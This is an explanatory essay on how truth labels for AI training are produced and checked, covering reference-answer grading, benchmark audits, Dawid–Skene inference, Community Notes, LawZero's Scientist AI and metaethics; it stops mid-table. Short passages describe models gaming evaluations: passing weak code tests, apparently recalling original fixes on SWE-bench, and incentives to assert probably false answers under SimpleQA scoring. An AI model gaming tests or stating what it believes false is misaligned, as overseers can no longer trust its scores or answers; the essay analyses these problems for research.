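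A related arrangement in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) brought a larger improvement. PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had inserted an error into four of every five of these. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 80% of the time, so the specialists must have accepted many of the inserted errors.

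Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' task. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with the recorded label, it had to submit evidence and a written rationale. The specialist compared these with the existing rationale and replaced the label if the checker's case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%.

Here a model argued against an existing label, rather than against another model as in a debate. The result still supports the idea that people judge better when they compare two developed cases than when they start with none. It does not isolate that effect, because the specialists also saw the claims repeatedly and received better evidence each time. The method does not help when both rationales share a mistake. Huang and colleagues also tried an AI system in the specialist's place and report that it settled disputes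 successfully, which would mean that a model decides the labels used to test other models.

### Reference answers

With reference answers, people make the judgement once, in advance, and a program applies it to every model. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions that is now a standard measure of factual knowledge. Its creators restricted it to short answers because arbitrary claims are hard to evaluate and a long answer can contain dozens of them. According to Bang and colleagues, each question had to have a single answer that is supported by evidence and will not change over time. These conditions exclude most disputes before any model is tested.

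A language model grades the answers. In the *Cortex* (2026) version of the prompt, an answer is correct if it gives the same information as the "gold target" and adds nothing that contradicts it. An answer that is too vague or admits ignorance counts as not attempted. The grader compares the answer only with the target, so a false target produces a wrong label.

The final score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For N questions, C correct answers and W wrong ones, it works out as

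F = 2C / (N + C + W).

*Thomson* (2026), which uses a revised version of SimpleQA, describes abstention under this score as "neither free nor fatal". By the score's formula, a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above F/2, half the model's score. A model that scores 55.6% therefore gains by guessing whenever it thinks its answer is more than 28% likely to be right. A model trained on this score would learn to state many things that it considers probably false.

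Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced the revised version, *SimpleQA Verified*, after finding wrong labels and heavy repetition in the original, which had, for example, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. At one stage, they compared the sources for the 1,218 remaining questions and dropped 145 that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. At another, they removed 809 questions because publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites, so a criterion unrelated to truth affected which truths the test covers.

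Haas and colleagues also had to decide how exact a numerical answer must be. The old instructions required an answer to match the reference to the last significant figure. The new ones give a range, so any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct for Lilongwe. Adding ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, although neither the model nor the questions had changed.

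Other tests tie their answers more explicitly to a particular source. In one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), every reference answer must have explicit support in Wikipedia. This part tests whether models remember facts that were probably in their training data, and Wikipedia is a good guide to those facts. However, an answer that corrects an error in Wikipedia would be marked wrong.

### Checking long answers against documents

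Because a long answer has no single reference to match, a typical checker splits it into claims, searches for documents about each one and uses a language model to judge whether the documents support it. *Thomson* describes a simpler case, FACTS Grounding, in which the documents come with the question and three models judge whether the documents support everything in the answer. An answer that repeats a mistake in the documents can still pass.

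Labelling schemes treat missing evidence differently. Huang and colleagues allow three labels, "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", and label a sentence inconclusive if any part of it is. The labelling prompt in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) permits only "true" and "false" and forbids an empty reply, so the labeller must mark a claim true or false even when the reference text does not address it.

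Existing labels of this kind also contain plain mistakes. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) found the sentence "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona" marked as true in a dataset for correcting false claims. The paper's system produced the right correction but received no credit for it.

Huang and colleagues also object that a cited source may support a claim that the wider scientific literature does not, since the source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. Their checker therefore reads the whole report, searches widely and runs follow-up queries on each document. According to Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the checker's verdicts matched 83.4% of the labels in their benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the best traditional checker. The comparison may favour the new checker, because the labels had been revised partly in response to challenges from AI checkers.

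### Proof assistants and code tests

Proof assistants come closest to providing labels without human judgement. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. The result does not depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it.

Using Lean still requires a judgement about whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, every positive whole number has finitely many divisors. If someone formalises this but omits "positive", the statement becomes false, because every whole number divides zero. A model could then submit a disproof, and Lean would correctly accept it, although the intended theorem is true.

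In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, accepts only Lean proofs as solutions to 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose the problems for their significance and difficulty. An existing Google project had formalised 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI directed an AI system to formalise the other 18. Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

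Formal checking also takes a lot of work. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A training process that rewards only formal proofs would give no reward for a correct argument that nobody has formalised.

Code tests play the same role for software. A programmer writes inputs and their expected outputs, and a program counts as correct if it passes. Tests are weaker than proofs because a finite set of them leaves most inputs unchecked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing two simple tests, the models learned to pass simple tests.

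### Errors in mathematics and code

Three audits in 2026 found many wrong labels in mathematics and programming, even though these are the fields where people disagree least about what is true.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that produces its answer. The label depends on the reference answer, and no proof is required. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* on 12 June that it had addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An error can be in a problem's wording rather than its answer, so the share of wrong reference answers may be lower than 42%.

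SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is seriously flawed.

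The most common flaw was a test that required details not given in the task description. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Such tests can reward a model for remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and that its reasoning on one of them mentioned the relevant release of the software.

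OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the test's 731 tasks for closer study. AI investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken.

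These figures come from test sets, and error rates in training sets may differ. But test sets usually receive more scrutiny, so there is little reason to expect training labels to be cleaner. The first OpenAI audit started from problems that a model had failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct code but not tests that accept faulty code. Tests that accept faulty code matter more for training, because they would reward the model for being wrong.

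In all three audits, reviewers overruled the reference answers and tests by rechecking the mathematics and the software, without needing a definition of truth.

### The five statements

The table shows how the five statements from the start would be labeled by a fact-checker who follows TruthfulQA's instructions, by comparison with reference answers or documents, and by an automatic checker.

| Statement | Human fact-checker | Reference answer or document | Automatic checker |
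|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 408 | True, after a calculation | True if the stored answer is 408 | True, by calculation or proof |
| Neptune was discovered in 1846 | True, on the evidence of histories | True if the stored date is 1846 | No verdict unless someone supplies the date |
| Minimum-wage rises reduce employment | Depends on the description chosen | Unsuitable for a short-answer test; otherwise depends on the documents | No verdict |
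| It will rain in Lisbon tomorrow | No firm verdict until the day has passed | Usable afterwards, with the date added | True or false afterwards, from a rain gauge |
| Eating meat is wrong | "Subjective", which counts as truthful | Unsuitable for a short-answer test; otherwise depends on the documents | No verdict |

Preference ratings would produce a label for all five, including the last, since a rater can always prefer one answer to another.

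The rain gauge is the strongest anchor in the table, but a person still has to choose the weather station and decide how many millimetres count as rain. If a fact-checker rated the claim that minimum wage rises reduce employment "sometimes true", it would score 0.2, which counts as false. The opposite claim could get the same rating and also count as false. A hedged answer could pass as a "qualified truth".

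The claim about meat shows that the rule for hard cases affects what a model learns to assert. Under TruthfulQA's scores, "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong" both count as truthful because they are subjective, so a model trained on those scores could assert either. Under a rule that fails every claim the supplied documents do not support, both fail if the documents are about something else, and a model trained on that rule would learn to assert neither.

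## Inferring the truth from conflicting reports

When fact-checkers give the same claim different labels, a developer has to combine their verdicts into one number before using them in training. One family of methods treats the truth of the claim as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and infers it from the conflicting reports. The output is a probability that the claim is true, which can serve as the label ℓ(s).

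### How often judges disagree about facts

Two judges who label claims carelessly will still agree fairly often by luck. Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, which corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A is the share of claims on which the judges agree. E is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. If two judges each call 80% of claims true, E is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If they agree on 84% of the claims, kappa is only 0.5.

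Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) measured agreement between annotators on *FEVER*, a large collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences. Annotators decided whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it or contained too little information to tell. Five annotators labelled each of about 7,500 claims, with a kappa of 0.68. They still disagreed a good deal, even though they all used Wikipedia as the authority.

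Professional fact-checkers do their own research, which gives them more room to disagree. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar and colleagues had three fact-checkers research and rate 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. The correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings averaged 0.62 out of a possible 1. The researchers also asked 1,128 laypeople to rate the articles' headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

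Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared verdicts from PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true".

Some of these disagreements come from plain errors, like those of the specialists who accepted research claims with planted mistakes. Others arise because people read a claim differently or tolerate different amounts of inaccuracy before they stop calling it true. The methods below mostly treat all these disagreements as errors about a single fact, though disagreements over values may not involve such a fact.

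### Majority voting

The simplest method gives each claim the label that most judges chose. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every judge is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single judge. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. With three such judges, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

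A majority vote wastes information when the judges differ in skill. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, and judges B and C are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so a developer would do better to follow A and ignore the others.

Now suppose A calls a claim false while B and C call it true. The majority says true. A developer who knows the accuracies can instead ask how probable these three votes are in each case:

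- If the claim is true, A is wrong and B and C are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.
- If the claim is false, A is right and B and C are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.

If the claim seemed equally likely to be true or false before the vote, the probability that it is true is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.2, so A's answer is more likely to be correct than the majority's. This result depends on the prior probability. A developer who had been 80% confident that the claim was true would end at 50%.

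### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their judges are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the judges' accuracy and the correct labels together. In their example, five anaesthetists had graded the fitness of 45 patients for a general anaesthetic, and nobody knew the true grades.

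The model gives each judge j two accuracies, the probability aⱼ of calling a true claim true and the probability bⱼ of calling a false claim false. Having two accuracies allows for a judge who rarely accepts a false claim but often rejects a true one. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if judge j calls claim i true and 0 otherwise, and let qᵢ be the current estimate of the probability that claim i is true. The procedure runs as follows.

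1. Set each qᵢ to the share of judges who called claim i true.
2. Estimate the judges' accuracies from the current probabilities: aⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢxᵢⱼ / Σᵢ qᵢ and bⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ). Set ρ, the estimated share of true claims, to the average of the qᵢ.
3. Re-estimate the claims. For claim i, let Tᵢ be ρ multiplied by aⱼ for every judge who voted true and by 1 − aⱼ for every judge who voted false. Let Fᵢ be 1 − ρ multiplied by 1 − bⱼ for every true vote and by bⱼ for every false vote. The new qᵢ is Tᵢ / (Tᵢ + Fᵢ).
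4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Each round makes the recorded votes at least as probable under the model as before. The procedure can still settle on a solution that is not the best one, so the starting point matters.

Rating judges by the labels and labels by the judges works, though it may seem circular, because independent judges can agree more often than chance would produce only if the truth influences their votes. In the simple case where each judge has a single accuracy p, let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who flips a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. For any two independent judges, the share of claims they agree on minus the share they disagree on equals the product of their d values.

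Judges A, B and C from the example have d values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Over many claims, A therefore agrees with B 58% of the time and with C 58% of the time, while B and C agree 52% of the time. The differences between agreement and disagreement are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. A program that sees only these differences can calculate

d_A² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64,

so d_A is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. Nobody has told the program the truth of a single claim.

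### True/false reversal

The equation has a second solution, because −0.8 squared is also 0.64. This solution gives A, B and C accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so all three judges would be wrong more often than right.

Now suppose A is right with probability 0.1, and B and C with probability 0.4 each. The votes are the same: A says false, B and C say true. If the claim is true, A is wrong and B and C are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is false, A is right and B and C are wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The claim is therefore true with probability 0.8, whereas the earlier accuracies gave 0.2. Both sets of accuracies make the votes equally probable, so the votes give no reason to prefer one result to the other.

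Collecting more votes does not help, because replacing each accuracy with its opposite and swapping "true" and "false" for every claim leaves the probability of the whole record unchanged. Versions of this *true/false reversal* are also a problem for objectives built on consistency or on predicting other answers.

To choose between the two solutions, a developer has to assume something about the judges that the votes do not show, usually that they are right more often than chance. Step 1 of the procedure makes this assumption implicitly by initially giving the higher probability to whatever the majority said. If the developer started from the opposite probabilities, the procedure would settle on the reversed solution. The developer could also choose between the solutions by using a few claims with independently established answers as an anchor.

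The assumption is reasonable if the judges are looking up the year Neptune was discovered. It is less safe for common misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA, since most members of a group could share the same one. Reversing every label would not fix those errors, because the same people may be reliable on everything else.

### Shared errors and copied reports

The calculation also assumes that, whether a claim is true or false, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails if judges share a source, and the model can then reward the wrong people.

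Suppose A and B both copy their verdicts from the same almanac, which is right 70% of the time, while C works independently and is right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 66% of the claims. The agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is therefore 1 for A and B, and 0.32 for either of them paired with C. The formula gives d_A² = (1 × 0.32) / 0.32 = 1, which means an estimated accuracy of 100% for A and, by the same calculation, for B. C's estimated accuracy is only 66%. When the almanac is wrong and C is right, the model assigns probability 1 to the almanac's verdict.

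With three judges, these agreement rates don't reveal the problem. A fourth independent judge would help, because the six agreement rates would no longer fit any set of four accuracies. But if most judges use the almanac, the best fit will still tend to favour the almanac's answers.

A developer cannot avoid the problem just by using many AI models as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement among ten models may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges.

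Companies face the same difficulty when they merge databases, and researchers call the task of resolving it *truth discovery*. For example, three websites might give three different birth dates for George Washington. A typical program first gives every website equal weight and picks the value with the most votes. It then gives more weight to websites that often supplied the chosen values, recounts the votes, and repeats this process until the results stop changing.

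Some of these programs also look for copying and give copied values less weight or none. Shared mistakes are a useful clue, because two websites can easily find the correct date independently but are less likely to arrive at the same unusual wrong one. A widespread myth is harder to detect this way, since people can repeat it in their own words without having read one another.

A designer also has to specify whether a question has one answer or several. Two different birth dates for the same person conflict, but a book can have two authors. If one website lists only Stephen Hawking as the author of *The Nature of Space and Time* and another lists only Roger Penrose, both are partly right. A program that allows only one author per book would mark at least one of them wrong.

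### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses an algorithm designed to discount shared errors that come from political loyalty. In its Community Notes programme, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, users write short notes to correct or add context to posts. Other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". From these ratings, the algorithm determines which notes the public sees.

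It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and iᵤ is the user's tendency to rate notes as helpful. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is large when both are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the model adjusts for viewpoint and leniency. X uses iₙ to decide which notes to publish.

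The program has no labels showing which side a user or a note is on. It chooses all these numbers at once to bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty has a weight of 0.15 for iᵤ and iₙ and 0.03 for the viewpoint numbers. The model therefore tends to explain a pattern of ratings by viewpoint first, where viewpoint can explain it.

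Suppose users fall into two camps with fᵤ equal to 1 and −1, μ is 0.5, and nobody is unusually lenient. Count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If the first camp approves of a note and the second rejects it, the model fits the ratings exactly with iₙ = 0 and fₙ = 0.5. If both camps approve of another note, the exact fit is iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. The penalties would shift these figures somewhat. Only the second note scores well, even if the first camp is nine times as large and 90% of the first note's ratings are favourable. Researchers call this *bridging* because it rewards agreement across viewpoints.

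In the core model, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear in public. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reports that a note counts as "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) puts this threshold at −0.05. Notes in between stay hidden while more ratings come in.

Reversing the sign of every viewpoint number only swaps the names of the two camps and leaves the predictions unchanged. The algorithm cannot swap "helpful" and "not helpful" in the same way, because users supply that distinction in their ratings. Users also decide what "helpful" means. The latent variable is broad approval, which is connected to truth only as far as people on both sides value accuracy.

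A false note that both camps believe can therefore pass, and a true note that one camp rejects can fail. An accurate note about minimum wages, for example, might stay hidden for years. The algorithm also measures disagreement along only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the model has no separate term for loyalties that cut across the main divide.

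A note may have few ratings. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, reports that in the first rollout the median note had 4 ratings and the median rater had rated 8 notes. It describes the estimates as noisy and most of the notes as highly polarised. Ratings may also become less sincere over time. *Auditing the Auditors* notes that a "not helpful" verdict can count against users who had marked the note helpful, which gives them a reason to rate notes by what they think others will approve.

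*Birdwatch* found that this algorithm outperformed the tested alternatives on readers' informed understanding and on how widely people found the notes helpful. Users who saw the selected notes were also less likely to share the posts. For *Request a Note* (2025), researchers ran the public code and obtained the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Outsiders can therefore verify the computation, but doing so does not show whether the notes are true.

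In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination* (2024), Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues judged 97.5% of a random sample of 205 notes to be entirely accurate. This is strong evidence that bridging can select accurate notes on a politically charged medical subject. However, the study covers one topic, on which researchers could consult a large scientific literature, and it does not show how many accurate notes the algorithm withheld.

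### The Scientist AI

The methods so far need judges to vote on a prepared list of claims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to infer what is true from ordinary text, in which people make claims unprompted. The central component of their system, the research organisation LawZero's Scientist AI, is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05.

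Before training, a step called *contextualization* turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation states a measured value, the output of a computation or a proven result. A communication act states that a named source said something, and includes details such as the place and date. Most text becomes a communication act. Such a record can be true even when the claim it reports is false, as in the paper's example that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

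"S asserted X" and "X" are thus separate statements with separate probabilities. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained to predict that text would learn to repeat the claim. With contextualised data, the Predictor would mainly learn about the people who write such text, and need not assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

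The target of training is a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(X) = P₀(X | Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, the probability before any data, and Dₙ is the set of n records. The prior should favour models of the world with short descriptions. Since a communication act leaves the truth of X open, X is a latent variable. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record is "S asserted X", the proposals must include "X is true". The Predictor assigns a probability to each proposal, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they account for the records.

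The inference resembles the calculation with judges A, B and C. Suppose 100 of a source's past claims have been checked by measurement, and 90 were right. The source then asserts X, which nobody has measured. If X was as likely to be true as false beforehand, and the source is equally likely to be wrong whether X is true or false, the probability of X becomes 0.9. The Predictor can estimate the source's reliability from the measured claims, so it does not have to assume that sources do better than chance.

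The proposal is much more flexible than the Dawid–Skene model, because its latent statements can be about anything people can put into words, including a source's motives or what it copied. If the Predictor infers that a thousand websites repeated one press release, it can treat them as roughly one report. Whether it makes this inference in practice depends on how well training works.

### Requirements without an algorithm

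Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm for it. An implementation would have to read enormous amounts of text, identify who asserted what, and turn vague sentences into statements that are definitely true or false. Each step can introduce errors. For example, if a program recorded a quotation as the view of the journalist who reported it, it would distort the Predictor's estimate of that journalist's reliability.

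Bengio and colleagues also require the training objective to have the Bayesian posterior as its only minimum, but they leave the choice of a concrete objective open. They further require that at least one model within the system's range be correct and that the records become informative enough to identify how the world works.

Bengio and colleagues then argue that confident mistakes become rare as training continues. The proof is short because they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. They define a mistake as a departure from the posterior, but the posterior can itself be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are insufficient. The result is therefore more direct support for the Predictor's honesty about the evidence than for the truth of its answers.

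The accuracy argument applies only to statements with a definite truth value. For contested moral claims, the records show who said what, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the Predictor will find the moral truth, if there is one.

### What "X is true" means to the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what "X is true" means from the evidence the statement helps to explain, without being given a definition of truth. If compound C is toxic, that fact can explain a laboratory measurement, a warning in a Japanese manual, a poisoning report and a chemist's denial that C is safe. The same words describe both the hidden fact and what people claim about it, so a single shared meaning should be the most compact way to represent the data. A Predictor that gave "X is true" a nonstandard meaning would need a longer description and would fit the related evidence less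 well.

Much of the evidence that fits "X is true" also fits "X is the accepted view among people whom others trust". Either would explain why manuals, reports and chemists agree. Measurements can distinguish the two when the accepted view is wrong. Without measurements, the records may not distinguish them, and the Predictor could label the accepted view as truth.

Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually come first in the chain of causes. People tend to believe that C is toxic because it is toxic, so a model that includes the fact should explain the whole body of records better than one that treats each assertion separately. They present this as an assumption for experiments to test. It is plausible for chemistry but weaker for the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, which people assert because of tradition rather than because it is true. The Predictor would have to detect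 this difference from other evidence, such as how people's luck turns out.

Krestnikov's results with coherent false rules give some reason for caution about using economy of description to infer the truth. But those small models only predicted text, and they had no records marked as measurements or proofs. The results are therefore relevant mainly to subjects where the Scientist AI would also have few such records.

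A source that is reliable in one area may also be unreliable in another. Economists' statements about last year's employment figures are easy to check, so the Predictor could learn which economists report them accurately. It would still have to assume that they are also reliable about whether minimum-wage rises caused those figures. Bengio and colleagues rely on the structure of language and on mechanisms shared across cases to support such inferences, and they recommend uncertainty or abstention where the support is weak.

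### Who decides what counts as an observation

The division into two kinds of record gives the people who design contextualization considerable authority. In exact Bayesian inference, anything entered as an observation has probability 1 from then on. If the designers admit a false statement in factual form, no number of contrary reports can lower its probability, whereas better evidence could if they had recorded it as somebody's claim.

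For this reason the process treats sources as communication acts by default. The boundary between factual statements and communicated claims is still hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues write "The Earth orbits the Sun" in factual form and allow designers to assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements. They also want scientific theories that people communicate to be entered as claims, so that the Predictor does not have to accept the current consensus. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Scientists reached that conclusion by combining many studies and ruling out other explanations, and tobacco companies disputed it for years. Someone has to decide when such a conclusion is secure enough to count as an observation.

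Even a plain measurement involves choices. LawZero's other example is the statement that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. Someone chose the weather stations and a way to average their readings, and most readers know the result only because an institution published it. A cautious designer could record only that the institution reported the figure, and treat the temperature itself as a latent variable. But if designers did this for every statement, the Predictor would have almost nothing but reports, and the problem of reversal would return. The designers therefore have to choose some statements for the system to accept without further inference.

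### Evidence so far

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains no experiments. Bengio and colleagues list testing contextualization empirically among their future work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the project as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues also suggest specific tests, such as giving the Predictor the same claim both in factual form and as somebody's assertion, and checking that the answers differ in the right way. Another test is whether paraphrases and translations of a claim receive the same probability.

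The nearest available evidence comes from models with no such training. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current language models combine hidden causes consistently. In one task, a model saw reports about a claim X from up to three sources, together with each source's record on earlier claims. Separate prompts asked for the probability of X, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability of X if that source was careful or careless. These answers should satisfy

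P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z),

where z runs over the possibilities for the source. If a source is careful with probability 0.7, and X has probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it is careless, the direct answer should be 0.78.

Across all the tasks with hidden causes, the direct and combined answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three other models had much larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The models did worst on claims with several linked parts when reliability was described only in words such as "usually".

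Inconsistent answers also tended to be less accurate in every model. But consistency did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent model, yet the average error in its direct answers was equivalent to about 8 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

These results suggest that current models can do part of the reasoning the Scientist AI needs, at least on short, tidy problems. Potash could calculate the correct probabilities because he had generated the records from known rules. The tests therefore leave out the hardest parts of the proposal: extracting claims from real text, recognising shared sources, and giving "X is true" the intended meaning when no measurement is available.

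## Labelling claims about values

Methods that infer a claim's truth from conflicting reports assume that the claim has a truth value, but "Eating meat is wrong" may not have one. Philosophers disagree about this in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, and their answers imply different labels for such claims.

### Four views of moral claims

Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false, that some are true, and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. The label for "eating meat is wrong" is then 1 or 0, though perhaps nobody knows which. Realism fits the way people argue about morality. People who turned against slavery thought they had discovered a mistake, and if a whole society approved of slavery, a realist can say that the whole society was wrong. Sharon Street (2006) argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist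 Theories of Value* that natural selection shaped people's moral judgements by favouring those that helped them survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those judgements also matched independent moral facts. Some realists answer that reasoning can correct moral instincts, as it has corrected instincts about physics. Street's argument should worry a developer even if realism is true, because it casts doubt on using human raters to test whether moral labels are correct.

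Error theorists agree with realists about what moral claims mean but think nothing in the world makes them true. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that moral claims are meant to describe requirements that bind people whatever they want. He thought such requirements would be unlike anything else in the universe and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. "Eating meat is wrong" therefore gets 0, and so does "eating meat is morally permissible" if it appeals to the same kind of objective standard. The bare denial "it is not the case that eating meat is wrong" gets 1, although a model that repeated it would sound as if it were defending eating meat. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo objected that Mackie's argument would also rule out requirements on belief, such as "you ought to believe what the evidence supports". Without those requirements,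 he argued, nobody would have a reason to believe the error theory.

According to expressivists, a moral sentence expresses an attitude instead of describing a fact. A. J. Ayer wrote in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that telling someone "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds no factual content to "you stole that money", and is like saying "you stole that money" in a tone of horror. On Ayer's version, neither 1 nor 0 is a correct label for a moral claim. Expressivism explains why moral convictions tend to motivate action, and why two people can agree on every fact about farming and still disagree about eating meat.

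Peter Geach (1965) set out the standard objection to expressivism in *Assertion*. Someone can accept "if eating meat is wrong, then feeding it to children is wrong" without disapproving of eating meat, so "eating meat is wrong" does not express disapproval in that sentence. But the words must mean the same thing there as they do on their own, or it would be invalid to infer from the conditional and "eating meat is wrong" that feeding meat to children is wrong. Expressivists have offered several solutions, but none has won general acceptance.

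Simon Blackburn's version, quasi-realism, keeps the word "true". *Ruling Passions* (1998) draws on Ramsey's deflationist view of truth, so "it is true that eating meat is wrong" expresses the same attitude as "eating meat is wrong". Two raters can therefore use "true" properly and still label the claim differently, 1 if they disapprove of eating meat and 0 if they don't. A developer can ask whether the raters knew the facts and whether their attitudes were consistent, but has no independent check on the label, because calling it mistaken means taking a moral position.

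Relativists make the label for a statement s depend on a moral framework f as well, so it becomes ℓ(s, f). Gilbert Harman (1975), in *Moral Relativism Defended*, compared certain moral judgements to the judgement that something is large, which makes sense only relative to a comparison class. "Eating meat is wrong" could be true relative to Jain ethics and false relative to the code of a cattle-herding society. This explains why moral disagreements between societies last so long without supposing that all but one of them have missed the facts. The main objection is that if a Jain and a herder each describe their own framework, both are right and neither contradicts the other, yet they seem to disagree.

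A developer could not settle how to label claims about values by appointing philosophers as the authority, because philosophers disagree. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 48% thought eating both animals and animal products was permissible in ordinary circumstances, while about 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

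### Five policies for one divided vote

Suppose 100 raters judge the claim "eating meat is wrong", and 60 mark it true and 40 mark it false. A developer who has no settled metaethics still has to decide how to label the claim in the training data.

| Policy | Label | What the model learns to say |
|---|---|---|
| Force true or false | 1 | Eating meat is wrong. |
| Add a third label | "Disputed" | Whether eating meat is wrong is disputed. |
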